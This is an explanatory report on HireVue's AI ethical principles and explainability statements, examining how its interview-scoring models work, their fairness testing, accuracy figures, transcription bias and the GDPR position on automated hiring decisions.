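# HireVue's AI ethical principles and AI explainability statement

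## What did HireVue publish, and what do its ethical principles commit it to?

HireVue is a Utah company that sells employers software for screening job applicants. Its older product is the recorded video interview, in which applicants answer a set list of questions alone on a phone or laptop camera and a recruiter watches the recording later. It also sells online tests, including short games that measure abilities such as memory or numeracy. In a February 2019 press release, HireVue (2019) reported more than 700 customers, including over a third of the Fortune 100, and nine million interviews. By November 2026, *Better hiring science means better hiring results*, a page on the company's website, gave a combined total of 250 million interviews and assessments.

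Not every HireVue interview involves AI. An undated early statement, HireVue's *Commitment to Fair and Unbiased Hiring*, describes the video product as hosting only, and the AI-driven assessments as an optional add-on that some customers bought. Harwell (2019) reports in a Washington Post article, *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job*, that the add-on dates from 2014 and that more than 100 employers used it, compared with more than 700 for the video software. Goldman Sachs used the interviews but not the computer-generated scores.

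In 2019, HireVue's AI-scored interviews assessed applicants' faces and voices as well as their words. Nathan Mondragon, HireVue's chief industrial-organizational psychologist (a specialist in behavior at work), told Harwell that facial movements could make up 29% of a score. The applicant's words and vocal features such as tone made up the rest. *In re HireVue*, a case page from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, attributes to HireVue a range of 10% to 30% for facial expressions. HireVue's early statement described expressions as "a very small percentage of the characteristics reviewed" by the model. Both accounts can be true, since a few inputs among tens of thousands can account for a large part of the score. HireVue removed visual analysis from new assessments early in 2020, and its AI now scores interviews from a transcript alone.

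### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

Fairness, in HireVue's documents, mostly means avoiding adverse impact, which means a substantially lower selection rate for one demographic group than for another. US regulators use a rough threshold called the four-fifths rule: a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate can be evidence of adverse impact. For example, if 60 of 100 applicants pass in one group and 45 of 100 pass in another, the ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, which is below the threshold.

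The ratio is unreliable in small samples. If six of ten applicants pass in one group and four of ten in the other, the ratio is worse, at 0.67, but chance alone would often produce a gap that large. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* lists other checks the company runs. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if group membership made no difference. A "2 Standard Deviations" test is a rougher way to check whether a gap could be due to chance. The gap in the 60-and-45 example just exceeds that threshold, at about 2.1 standard deviations. Cohen's d measures the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations.

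The ratio also depends on the pass mark. Two groups with different average scores will have a ratio near 1 if almost everybody passes, and usually a much lower one if only the top few do. Employers set the pass mark, according to HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide*, a reference for corporate buyers. HireVue can test a model before launch, but the ratio in actual use depends partly on the pass mark the employer chooses.

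### The publication history

HireVue announced its AI ethical principles and its Expert Advisory Board together on 5 February 2019. The first explainability statement followed on 31 March 2022. HireVue (2022) presented it as a non-technical account for customers, regulators and the public. The London consultancy Best Practice AI, the law firm Simmons & Simmons and the barrister Jacob Turner helped to prepare it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reviewed it, but HireVue's announcement does not include the regulator's opinion.

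HireVue's *Explainability Statement* (2022 edition) is meant both to explain the company's AI to the public and to help customers meet their duties under European data protection law, which treats the employer as the "controller" of an applicant's data and HireVue as a "processor". By 2025, the stated purpose also covered HireVue's own position as a "provider" under the EU AI Act.

A second edition came out in 2024. HireVue (2024) listed the changes in a post on 26 September that year: new scoring models, more detail on the games and on testing, and a fuller account of how candidates can opt out of AI scoring. The 2025 edition took effect on 16 June 2025. Its web page, HireVue's *T2O Explainability Statement* (2025), still contains the phrase "This 2024 version" and repeats the 2024 list of changes, so it does not show what was new in 2025.

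There is apparently a 2026 edition of the explainability statement as well. The September 2026 version of the *AI Readiness Guide* cites pages from it, as far as page 33, but has the placeholder "link when final published" where the link should be. No public copy could be found in early December 2026. HireVue's website links to an explainability statement without giving its year. So for now, some of the answers HireVue gives to corporate buyers rely on a document that applicants and outside researchers cannot check.

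### The five principles

The headings have not changed between the 2019 press release and the 2025 edition. In them HireVue makes five commitments:

1. It is committed to "benefiting society".
2. It designs its products "to promote diversity and fairness".
3. It designs them "to help people make better decisions".
4. It designs them "for privacy and data protection".
5. It tests and validates them "continuously".

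HireVue's *AI Ethical Principles* (2019) explains each principle in a paragraph. A useful way to read them is to ask what evidence would show that HireVue had broken one.

It is hard to think of evidence that would show HireVue had broken its first principle. The company commits to understanding its software's impact and being thoughtful in doing "the greatest good", but names no measure of either. Harm to some applicants would not show a breach, because it can be consistent with the greatest good overall. The reported benefits are mostly for customers. Harwell reports that Unilever credited HireVue with saving 100,000 hours of interviewing a year and raising what Unilever called "diversity hires" by about 16%. The second figure does concern applicants, but it is reported without a comparison that would show what caused the rise.

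The second principle commits HireVue to "actively work to prevent" bias against "any group or individual", keep reviewing its datasets, and "strive" for diverse teams. Because these are promises of effort, a live model with a ratio of 0.75 would not by itself break them, but HireVue would if it found the ratio and left the model alone. *HireVue Assessments and Preventing Algorithmic Bias* describes a procedure for such cases, in which HireVue tests the model's predictions for adverse impact, removes the factors that contribute to it, retrains the model, and repeats the process. In an example from the 2022 edition, the word "aggressive" predicts a high rating for "Drive for Results", but men use it more than women. HireVue lowers the word's weight, which shrinks the gap and keeps most of the model's predictive power. An outsider would need both the test results and a log of what HireVue did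 next to detect a breach.

With this principle, HireVue also promises more than its tests can verify. The four-fifths rule and related statistical tests compare groups, so they cannot detect bias against an individual. In the same document, HireVue promises equal opportunity regardless of "gender, ethnicity, age, or disability status", but describes testing only for age, gender and ethnicity. It has published a peer-reviewed study of autistic candidates playing its games, but a single study of one condition does not replace routinely testing every model for disability bias.

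Of the five principles, Principle 3 contains the promise that is easiest to check. HireVue says it designs its products to give a clear understanding of what they predict, "the confidence in the prediction" and an appropriate explanation of the data. A report that gave a recruiter a score without indicating its reliability would fall short of that. The 2025 edition says the recruiter's report contains a description of the assessment, the competencies (job-related qualities such as teamwork), the candidate's performance on each, and an overall result relative to other candidates. It doesn't list a confidence level. The captions to the sample screens in the 2022 edition mention tiers, a breakdown by competency and a warning when an answer has too little content to score. The warning comes closest to a statement of confidence, but it only separates answers the system can score from answers it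 cannot.

The 2025 edition reports a correlation of 0.69 between HireVue's interview models and expert human ratings, and HireVue's help page *The science behind AI scored* gives 0.77. Both figures describe applicants on average, so an individual applicant's score can still be well off. At 0.69, the typical error in predicting an expert's rating is about 72% of the error from guessing the average for everybody (√(1 − 0.69²) ≈ 0.72). This matters most near the boundary between tiers. In the 2022 edition's example, a recruiter moves an applicant who scores 67 forward as top tier, but first watches the interview of one who scores 66 and may then reject them. HireVue recommends that employers show the tiers and switch off the numeric scores, which hides how close an applicant was to the boundary.

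The promise of explanation was also in doubt early on. About eight months after HireVue published the principles, its chief technology officer, Loren Larsen, told Harwell that the AI does not explain its decisions or give candidates their scores, which Larsen called "not relevant". Principle 3 does not say who should get the clear understanding, so HireVue could answer that it meant employers. But Harwell also found that the company did not always know how the system picked out a "future top performer". If that was right, HireVue could not always have given employers an explanation either.

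The fourth principle, on privacy, promises "opportunity for notice and consent" and "appropriate transparency and control over the use of data". Scoring applicants with AI without telling them would clearly breach it. EPIC alleged in 2019 that applicants could not opt out. The 2025 edition describes a consent screen before any AI-scored assessment and says that a recruiter will rate the interviews of applicants who decline, using the same rating scales. This practice, as HireVue describes it, fits the principle much better than the practice EPIC alleged.

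HireVue is less clear about the reuse of applicants' answers. The *AI Readiness Guide* says in one answer that HireVue built its scoring models on dedicated rating studies, and that data from live hiring does not retrain them "in real time". In another, it says that such data "can be used to train future versions of scoring models". Both can be true, but a buyer who read only the first would probably conclude that applicants' answers are never used for training. The 2025 edition's list of what the consent screen covers (why the employer uses AI, how HireVue developed it, how it evaluates answers, and so on) does not include reuse in later models. HireVue's separate privacy policy may cover this. If neither the consent screen nor the privacy policy does, HireVue is not keeping its promise of notice on this point.

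The last principle, "We validate and test continuously", has the strictest wording. HireVue says it tests "all" of its algorithms before use to confirm that they work as intended and produce unbiased outputs. After launch, it commits only to monitoring them "to the fullest extent possible", which depends on the customer because HireVue does not know the race or sex of most live applicants unless the employer supplies that information. When an employer does, the 2025 edition says, HireVue checks for adverse impact as needed, usually once a year. The *AI Readiness Guide* adds that there must be enough applicants to analyze, and that the annual analysis happens on projects led by HireVue's psychologists "when included in the customer agreement". HireVue also monitors the overall distribution of scores for each customer, which would reveal a model's scores drifting up or down, but not one group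 falling behind while the overall distribution stayed the same. An employer could therefore use a HireVue model for years with no check on its own applicants by group, and HireVue would still be complying with the text of the principle.

The document that sets out these principles is labeled "Originally published in 2019" and version 1.0, yet it describes HireVue's models as "analyzing only the content of a response". In 2019 they also analyzed faces and voices, as Mondragon told Harwell. Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that HireVue was still using intonation after it stopped analyzing faces. The 2019 press release and an entry in an OECD catalogue of AI tools, *Bias, AI ethics and the HireVue approach*, reproduce only the five headings, so neither shows the passage's original wording. The document also says that HireVue builds each model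 for a specific job role, which does not match the 2025 edition's description of 19 interview models, one for each competency.

### The Expert Advisory Board and the AI Governance Council

HireVue set up the Expert Advisory Board to advise on algorithmic bias, diversity and inclusion, and data privacy and security. The 2019 press release named its first four members. Suresh Venkatasubramanian was a computer scientist at the University of Utah known for work on algorithmic bias, and sat on the board of the American Civil Liberties Union of Utah. Sheryl Falk was a partner at the law firm Winston & Strawn, where she co-led the privacy and data security group. Michael Campion, a professor of management at Purdue University, had been president of the main US society for industrial-organizational psychology. The fourth, Ben Taylor, was barely an outsider. Taylor was chief AI officer of Ziff.ai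 but had earlier been HireVue's chief data scientist.

The board had already met once, at HireVue's headquarters, and HireVue said it had consulted the members on the principles but did not say what they had changed, if anything. Larsen told Recruiting Trends, in *Vendor Hopes to Combat ‘Societal Distrust’ of AI* (2019), that the board would meet twice a year and be available to staff in between. Larsen also hoped the board would help with communication about trust, which is a legitimate job for advisers but is public relations more than oversight. Later in 2019, HireVue told Harwell that the board regularly reviewed the company's algorithmic approach. At the time, HireVue was declining to open the system to an independent audit.

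The 2022 and 2025 editions describe the board in the same words and name no members. They say the current members "include a partner at a major law firm", industrial-organizational psychologists working in industry, and "a distinguished professor of management". Both editions list AI among the board's fields, but none of the members they describe is an AI specialist, although the word "include" means there may be others. No more recent list of names appears to be public, and neither does any advice the board has given, so there is no way to tell whether it ever objected to a product or whether HireVue acted on its objections.

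The *AI Readiness Guide* names a different body, the AI Governance Council, as the "authoritative body" for developing, deploying and overseeing all of HireVue's AI systems. The Chief Product Officer leads it. Its voting members come from legal and compliance, data science, product management, industrial-organizational psychology, and information security and privacy, and the marketing and human resources leads advise. Its stated purpose is to protect candidates, clients, employees and the company while "enabling responsible AI innovation". The members know the systems, and the council can presumably vote to stop a release, unlike a panel that meets twice a year to give advice. But all the voting departments are HireVue's own, and the council's leader is responsible for the products it reviews.

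## How does the explainability statement say candidates are scored?

A typical AI-scored assessment has four to six interview questions and two or three games, and takes 15 to 25 minutes. Each interview question targets one competency. According to the statement's 2025 edition, software transcribes each recorded answer, a language model turns the transcript into a list of numbers, and a regression turns the numbers into a rating. HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide*, which draws on the unpublished 2026 edition, describes the same three steps and gives the same accuracy figure, so the 2025 account is probably still current.

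### From speech to a rating

In a hypothetical answer, an applicant for a call center job describes a customer who could not understand a bill. The applicant went through the charges one at a time, then asked the customer to repeat back what each one was for.

Rev.ai, a third-party transcription program, turns the recording into text. In HireVue's tests on US English, it made fewer than one error per ten words on average. The later steps use only this transcript. HireVue dropped vocal features from new models in 2021. *The latest leap in Hirevue's assessment technology*, by its chief data scientist Lindsey Zuloaga (2021), says internal research had shown that these features added little accuracy. A separate HireVue product, AI Interviewer, does score fluency and pronunciation when it tests applicants' English. If the transcript has too little content, a person reviews the answer instead.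 The 2022 edition put the usual limit at five words, and the 2025 edition gives no number.

The language model is a version of RoBERTa, which Facebook designed in 2019. HireVue trained it further on more than 1.5 million interview transcripts and produced 19 versions, which it calls CUSTARD, each tuned to one competency. A CUSTARD model converts the transcript into 768 numbers. It processes each word together with its neighbors, so "bank" gives different numbers in a sentence about a river than in one about money. No single number stands for a trait such as politeness. HireVue still described RoBERTa as state of the art in 2025, which was well out of date, and it uses newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI in other products. But an older model can do well at a narrow task if it has enough examples to learn from.

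The regression then multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₇₆₈x₇₆₈

The x's are the numbers from CUSTARD, the b's are weights fixed during training, and ŷ is the predicted rating. The rating is on a behaviorally anchored rating scale (BARS), which ties each level to a described behavior. HireVue's scales have five levels: Novice, Developing, Intermediate, Advanced and Expert.

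The 2025 edition prints the scale for Communication, which covers seven behaviors, including "Verifies Understanding". At the Novice level, a person misunderstands messages and does not ask for clarification. At Intermediate, the person asks when something is unclear. At Expert, the person follows up unprompted to confirm that the message was understood. A human rater would probably put the call center applicant near the top on this behavior. The regression predicts the overall rating that trained people would give, perhaps 3.8 out of 5 in this invented case, without going through the seven behaviors one by one.

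Several of the behaviors, such as not dominating group discussions, require other people, so an applicant alone in front of a camera can only describe having done them. Neither the model nor a human rater can check whether the account is true.

### The ratings behind the models

The models learned from people's ratings. HireVue trained about 60 raters, and two or three of them scored each answer. It reports 99,411 ratings but elsewhere in the same document gives that number for "evaluated interview responses". Both cannot be correct, because each response received more than one rating. The breakdown by job level adds up to 99,361, so the figure probably counts answers, or about 5,200 per competency.

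HireVue calls the raters experts. The fullest account of them is in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, Journal of Applied Psychology, 2024), which describes an earlier round of the work. Four of the five authors worked at HireVue, and the fifth, Christopher Hartwell, worked at Utah State University. HireVue hired 30 raters with "limited prior experience rating interviews". They had an introduction of up to two hours, then a 60-to-90-minute session on each competency, in which they rated about five sample answers and discussed the results. Each then rated almost 2,500 answers alone. So "expert", at least in that round, meant trained for this task. According to HireVue's help page, however, the raters were industrial-organizational psychologists who compared notes until they agreed. The two accounts may describe different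 studies.

The raters in that study watched the videos, so an applicant's looks or accent could have affected their ratings. A model given only the transcript can reproduce such a bias only to the extent that the bias correlates with the words applicants use.

HireVue re-scored or removed answers on which the raters differed widely. Removing them from the training data is reasonable, since the model then learns from clearer examples. But if HireVue also removed them from the test data, the models would probably look more accurate than they are, because the test would lack the kinds of answers that are hardest to score, which real applicants will still give. HireVue does not report how many answers it removed, or whether it removed them before setting the test data aside.

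### Multipenalty optimization

A regression trained only to match ratings will also reproduce differences between groups in those ratings. Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, give an example. If managers rate men lower, the phrase "my husband" can become a useful predictor, simply because it suggests that the applicant is a woman. The authors, all five of them at HireVue, propose a remedy called multipenalty optimization. Training looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible:

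C_total = C_data + α·C_reg + β·C_diff

C_data is the prediction error. C_reg grows as the weights get larger, which discourages the model from fitting quirks of the training examples. C_diff is the penalty for group differences:

C_diff = Σₖ (mean score of group k − mean score of everybody)²

If the overall mean is 3.0 and two groups average 3.2 and 2.8, the penalty is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If training halves the gap, the penalty falls to 0.02, a quarter of what it was, so the formula penalizes large gaps disproportionately. The sum can include groups by sex, race and age at once.

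People choose α and β. When β is zero, the model does not account for group differences. Raising β shrinks those differences but usually reduces accuracy. Liff and colleagues report that two psychologists compared the results at different settings and chose the final settings, so the balance between accuracy and equal group averages was a judgment call. The 2025 edition does not give the values of α and β.

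The method requires data on applicants' group membership during training but not for scoring, and it applies the same weights to every applicant. Rottman and colleagues argue that it is therefore not disparate treatment, the US legal term for holding groups to different standards.

The paper compares multipenalty optimization with a version of the older remove-and-retrain procedure, using real video interviews. The older procedure drops the inputs that add most to group differences relative to the accuracy they provide. Both methods reduced group differences while largely keeping accuracy, but multipenalty optimization did better. In the paper's worked example of the older method, the correlation with ratings was 0.556 with all inputs, and the average gap between groups was 0.343 standard deviations. Removing 100 inputs brought these to 0.552 and 0.313, and removing 500 brought them to 0.529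 and 0.237. In total, the gap fell by 31% and the correlation by 5%. For the same reduction in the gap, the later removals lowered the correlation about twice as much as the first 100 did.

In Liff and colleagues' study, which also used the penalty, the gaps in model scores ranged from −0.14 to 0.06 standard deviations. HireVue did not have applicants' self-reported sex, race or age for these data, so it used software to predict them from video thumbnails. In an earlier test, the software predicted race or ethnicity correctly 87% of the time. Such errors mix the groups and tend to make gaps look smaller than they are. In samples from four employers, gaps by sex and race ranged from −0.20 to 0.10.

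In *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, Q. Chelsea Song, Chen Tang and their co-authors show that adjusting nonlinear algorithms to shrink group differences must create predictive bias, meaning that the same score predicts different results for different groups. They warn that this can penalize high-scoring members of racial minorities. HireVue's final regression is linear, but a similar problem can arise there. If one group actually performs better and training pushes the groups' average scores together, members of that group will tend to do better than their scores predict.

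How serious this is for HireVue depends on where the gaps come from. Removing a gap makes the scores more accurate if biased raters caused it, but less accurate if it reflects a real difference in skill, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone. Zuloaga presents the method as a way to stop models from passing on human bias. The gaps in the human ratings in Liff and colleagues' study averaged only −0.02, so removing them would distort the scores little, although gaps in opposite directions cancel out in that average.

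### Tests before deployment

HireVue tests a model's accuracy and fairness before the model scores a customer's applicants. It tests accuracy by comparing the model's scores with human ratings on answers the model has not processed before. It tests fairness by checking past applicants' scores for adverse impact with the four-fifths rule and the other statistics it lists, drawing on more than 900,000 applicant records. HireVue adjusts a model that fails, and every model must pass all the adverse impact tests "while maintaining satisfactory performance". HireVue does not define "satisfactory", so an outsider cannot tell how much accuracy it would give up before withdrawing a model.

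### What a correlation of 0.69 means

Squaring the average correlation of 0.69 shows that the scores account for about 48% of the variation in the human ratings.

Much of the unexplained part may be disagreement among the raters. Liff and colleagues estimated the reliability of their averaged ratings at 0.66, which is roughly the correlation to expect between two similar panels rating the same answers. Their models' scores also correlated with the panel's ratings at 0.66 on average, ranging from 0.55 to 0.74 across competencies, so the models matched the panel about as well as a second panel would have. If the 2025 ratings were equally reliable, about 34 of the 52 percentage points would be noise in the ratings and only about 18 something the model missed.

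That is good evidence that the models can stand in for these raters, but it does not show that the raters were right. If the raters all overrated people who tell a fluent story, the models would learn to do the same, and the correlation would still be high.

### Job performance and reliability

Interview scores correlate much less strongly with job performance, which is a harder test. Liff and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.24 across samples from five employers. For 259 customer service agents at a healthcare company, the performance measure was a three-question customer survey. For maintenance workers at a manufacturer, it was a single supervisor rating, on a three-point scale, after three months.

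At a correlation of 0.24, about 58% of people in the top half of scores would be in the top half of performers, compared with 42% of people in the bottom half (assuming both measures follow a bell curve). That difference could help an employer screening thousands of applicants, but a score is a weak guide to how any one applicant will perform. The true relationship may be stronger, since the 0.24 is not corrected for crude performance measures or for employers having already turned away weaker applicants. *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, a study on Amazon's research site, found a similar pattern with related language models. Their scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.74 with human scores, but their uncorrected correlations with supervisors' ratings of job performance were only 0.08 to 0.21.

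Liff and colleagues also compared the scores of people who took the same assessment twice, about six weeks apart on average, and found a correlation of 0.72. This is decent for an interview, where people may tell a different story each time, but a typical applicant's score would still move by about three quarters of a standard deviation between attempts.

Scores on different competencies also overlap considerably. Their average correlation was 0.58, and Communication's average correlation with the others was 0.74. An employer who buys scores for both adaptability and teamwork therefore gets some of the same information twice. This may be partly because HireVue had tuned the language model in this study to predict Communication ratings, then used its output for every competency. Tuning a separate CUSTARD model to each competency might reduce the overlap, but the 2025 edition does not report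 whether it did.

These results probably all come from the previous generation of models. The system in the study matches the one in the 2022 edition, including the 30 or so raters and the correlation of 0.66. HireVue cites the study in its 2025 edition but gives no figures there for how well CUSTARD scores predict job performance or how consistent they are between attempts. The newer models agree with raters slightly more, so they probably do about as well on both measures.

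### How HireVue explains a score

To find out what affects a score, HireVue deletes a sentence or phrase from the transcript, scores the answer again and measures the change. If an answer scores 3.8 for adaptability, and 3.4 without one sentence (invented numbers), that sentence added 0.4. HireVue then looks across many such results for topics with large effects. It reports that "handle change very easily" and "deal with challenges" matter in the adaptability model. It concludes that its models are "well-aligned" with the rating scales, but publishes no measure of that alignment.

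The first of those phrases is an odd choice, because a behavioral scale is supposed to reward what people did, and anybody can claim to handle change easily. The model may respond to the phrase mainly when it accompanies a real example, but HireVue does not show this. The method can also mislead when an applicant makes the same point twice, because deleting either sentence may barely change the score even if the point contributed a lot to it.

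The 2022 system also used a "binary bag of words" alongside its language model, CAKE. The bag of words recorded whether each word appeared in an answer and ignored order and grammar. Each word had its own weight in the regression, so HireVue could look up, for example, that saying "team" raised a teamwork score. HireVue said in 2022 that these features "add to our ability to explain". The 2025 edition no longer mentions them.

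| | 2022 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | CAKE | CUSTARD, one version per competency |
| Bag of words | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Regression | Ridge | Multipenalty optimized |
| Competencies in rater studies | 15 | 19 |
| Raters | About 30 | About 60 |
| Average correlation with ratings | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The regression changed mostly in name. Ridge regression uses only the first two terms of the formula above, but HireVue was already adding the group penalty to it, as Zuloaga's 2021 post and Liff and colleagues' study both show.

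Losing the bag of words matters more, because a reviewer could have gone through a list of word weights and objected to "my husband" or "aggressive". HireVue's *Breaking new ground in bias mitigation* puts the number of inputs at 16,000, most of which were probably individual words. With 768 unlabeled numbers, a reviewer has to run deletion experiments instead, which require access to the model. Even in 2022, the word weights only partly explained the score, since CAKE's 768 numbers also fed into it.

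In return, the new system should be harder to game with keywords, and it agrees with raters slightly more. The rise from 0.66 to 0.69 means its scores account for about four percentage points more of the variation in ratings. Some of that rise may come from the new raters and answers, because HireVue did not report both systems' results on the same test.

HireVue also revised what its raters look for. The 2022 Communication scale had a row for proper grammar, which also covered pace, volume and diction. The 2025 scale replaces that row with one for a communication style suited to the medium, and adds a row for professionalism. The change should help applicants who speak English as a second language, if the models learned from ratings made on the new scale. The rater studies go back six years, and HireVue does not say whether anyone re-rated the older answers.

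### The games

The cognitive games get harder when a player succeeds and easier when the player fails. One of them, Digitspan, tests working memory. A regression predicts cognitive ability from the game score and measures such as the ratio of levels won to lost and the highest level completed. To train it, HireVue had hundreds of people play the games and take conventional cognitive tests, using their test results as the correct answers. The games take about 6 to 15 minutes, compared with 30 to 45 for a conventional test.

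A separate exercise, Portrait, uses images and adjectives to measure the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. The 2025 edition does not say what HireVue trained Portrait's scores to match. It also gives no correlation between the cognitive games and the conventional tests, so this part of the assessment has no equivalent of the 0.69 figure.

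## What can candidates and employers learn from the statement, and what does it leave out?

The scoring model works only from the transcript, so an error in Rev.ai's transcription can change an applicant's score. HireVue measures such errors with the word error rate (WER), which counts words that are wrong, missing or added as a share of the words spoken. HireVue's 2022 edition and HireVue's 2025 edition break the rate down differently:

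| Speakers | Rev.ai | Other services tested | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, average | Under 10% | 15–25% | Both |
| Canada | 12% | 17% | 2022 |
| China | 22% | 45% | 2022 |
| White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants | 7–10% | 15–30% | 2025 |

In a 150-word answer, which takes about a minute to say, an error rate of 22% means 33 errors, compared with fewer than 15 at the US average rate.

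HireVue had also tested Rev.ai by ethnicity in 2022 but published no figures. The 2025 edition improves on this by including them, but it mentions the test by country of origin without giving the error rates. Ethnicity is a poor substitute for accent because "Asian" covers both people who grew up speaking English in California and people who learned it as adults in China. An average error rate of 10% for the group could therefore hide a rate twice as high for some of its members.

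The figures may also be old. Both editions describe tests that HireVue ran before it adopted Rev.ai, and HireVue's *Quarterly Product Release* (2024) lists "Rev.AI 2.0" transcription as a new feature of its newer platform. A newer version probably makes fewer errors, but HireVue does not say in the 2025 edition which version the figures describe.

### How transcription errors can affect scores

Many transcription errors are harmless, such as "a" for "the", but others remove evidence. The call center applicant in the earlier example asked the customer to repeat back what each charge was for. If "repeat back" is transcribed as "repeat bank", the transcript loses the phrase that shows the applicant checking that the customer understood. The error can also change how the language model represents nearby words, since the model processes each word in context.

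The *AI Readiness Guide* lists accent and dialect among the things HireVue's interview models do not consider, because scoring "operates on text only". The models receive no audio, but an accent can still change the text they receive. HireVue's adverse impact tests might detect a resulting gap between ethnic groups, but they would probably miss one between native and non-native speakers, because HireVue does not describe testing for that.

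An accent can also leave an applicant with no score. An undated HireVue help page lists "very strong accent" among the common causes of audio errors, along with background noise and low volume. According to the page, one failed question makes the whole interview fail. In the 2022 edition's text, a person reviews such answers, but in its flow chart, the applicant records the interview again.

The best direct evidence on whether these errors bias scores is fairly reassuring. In *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) used two samples of mock video interviews (n = 1,014 and 414). They transcribed the interviews in five ways, one human and four automatic, then trained and tested scoring models on each kind of transcript. They compared people who spoke English as a second language with other speakers, people of color with white people,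 and men with women. The commercial transcription services showed significant bias in nearly all comparisons. But the models' scores matched the observed scores about as well in each group, and the gaps between group averages did not change meaningfully.

One likely reason is that an answer usually contains several clues to the same quality, so the model can miss a few without much effect. But the study did not test HireVue's own models, and group averages can stay the same even if very poor transcripts lower a few applicants' scores. The size of the problem also varies by service. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that leading transcription services get many more words wrong when the speaker is Black than when the speaker is white. HireVue's range of 7–10% suggests a smaller gap for Rev.ai, although the group at 10% would still get about 43% more errors than the group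 at 7%.

Natalie Sheard of Melbourne Law School appears to have used the country figures in *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, her study of employers' use of AI hiring systems. A press report in the AI Incident Database gives some of the study's figures for one unnamed company. Only 6% of its training data came from Australia or New Zealand, and 36% of the applicants in the data were white. Its error rate was under 10% for US speakers and 12% to 22% for non-native speakers, with the highest rate for speakers from China. These figures all match the 2022 edition of HireVue's statement, while the 2025 edition gives 5% and 42% for the training data. The company is therefore almost certainly HireVue, and the source is almost certainly the 2022 edition.

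A researcher with only the 2025 edition could not have made Sheard's point about accents, but the older edition is still public. HireVue's *HV4 Explainability Statement* (2022) presents it as the statement for HV4, the company's older platform. The 2025 edition covers the newer platform, T2O. Readers should check which edition they have, because one copy on HireVue's site has the file name "2025 Short-Form" but contains the full 2022 text.

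### Who answers to the candidate

Under EU and UK data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. HireVue says that it is the processor and the employer is the controller. It concludes that most legal duties fall on the employer, and that applicants must go to the employer to challenge a decision.

This division makes some sense, because the employer chooses the pass mark and decides whom to hire. But HireVue writes the interview questions and trains the models, so the employer usually cannot tell whether a score is wrong. An applicant who suspects a transcription error has to persuade the employer to ask HireVue, whose science team then reviews the interview and rescores it if necessary. HireVue's policy is not to change a score without first speaking to the employer, even if it thinks the score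 is wrong. The option to contact the employer is also a setting the employer can configure.

HireVue's role is less clear when it reuses applicants' responses to train later models, which one of the guide's two answers on the subject allows. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a processor that sets its own purposes for using data is treated as a controller for that use. Improving a product that HireVue sells to all its customers looks more like HireVue's own purpose than one employer's, though HireVue's contracts may address this.

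### Whether a person decides

HireVue maintains in both editions that the final decision always belongs to the employer. The 2022 edition includes a flow chart of what recruiters do with each result:

- **Top tier (67–100%):** the recruiter advances the applicant.
- **Middle tier (36–66%):** the recruiter watches the interview, then advances the applicant, puts them on hold or rejects them.
- **Low tier (0–33%):** the recruiter watches the interview "if volumes are insufficient", and puts the applicant on hold or rejects them.

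"If volumes are insufficient" presumably means the higher tiers contain too few people. When those tiers contain enough, a recruiter following the chart can reject low-tier applicants without watching their interviews. The chart has no tier for 34% or 35%. This is probably a mistake, because a HireVue help page starts the middle tier at 34%. The 2025 edition omits the chart.

According to another HireVue help page, the percentages rank an applicant against everyone who has already taken the same assessment for the same employer. With the default tiers, about a third of applicants will therefore end up in the low tier, however good the pool is.

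An applicant's score can also depend on when they take the assessment. In HireVue's example, an applicant called Bob scores 68% and advances to a live interview. Five stronger applicants take the assessment the next day, and if HireVue scored Bob again, he would get 64%. On the 2022 chart, a recruiter would advance Bob at 68%, but at 64% would watch his interview first and might then reject him. HireVue leaves old scores unchanged because employers may already have acted on them, which is reasonable, but an equally good applicant who came two days later could land in a lower tier. A drop that large implies a pool of only about 80 people, so the effect should be small for employers with thousands of applicants, though scoring can begin with as few as 11.

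The chart also weakens one of HireVue's safeguards. Both editions acknowledge the worry that the system could miss exceptional people who give unusual answers. HireVue replies in part that employers can always watch the video. But if such a person lands in the low tier, the chart may not require anyone to watch it.

Neither edition of the statement mentions HireVue's automated rules, which can change an applicant's status without any action by a recruiter. HireVue's *Using Automated Actions* explains how to set up if-then rules, including ones that change an applicant's status almost immediately if the score is below a chosen number. The help page on audio errors says that customers will "often" use such rules to advance or reject people by score. It also says that most customers review videos, which implies that some do not. HireVue's *Advancement* explains that employers on the newer platform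 can automatically advance applicants above a chosen score, while the others stay where they are unless a recruiter moves them by hand. It warns employers to establish first that their questions are valid and fair. Another HireVue page recommends reviewing interviews from the top tier to the bottom, which would give every applicant a human review if the recruiter got that far.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them significantly. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Explicit consent is one exception, but an employer relying on it must still let the applicant obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

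In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores and rejected the argument that a company that only supplies scores leaves the decisions to its customers. In the case (C-634/21), a lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, since the lender usually cannot explain the score and the agency would not have to.

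If an employer automatically rejects everyone who scores below 34% without anyone looking at the applications, Article 22 probably applies even without the SCHUFA ruling. The low tier in the 2022 flow chart is closer to the SCHUFA case, because a recruiter formally rejects the applicant but the score largely determines the result. An employer whose recruiters watch every interview and often depart from the ranking can argue much more convincingly that people make the decisions. HireVue's general assurance therefore cannot establish whether Article 22 applies to a particular employer, and neither edition reports how often recruiters depart from the ranking.

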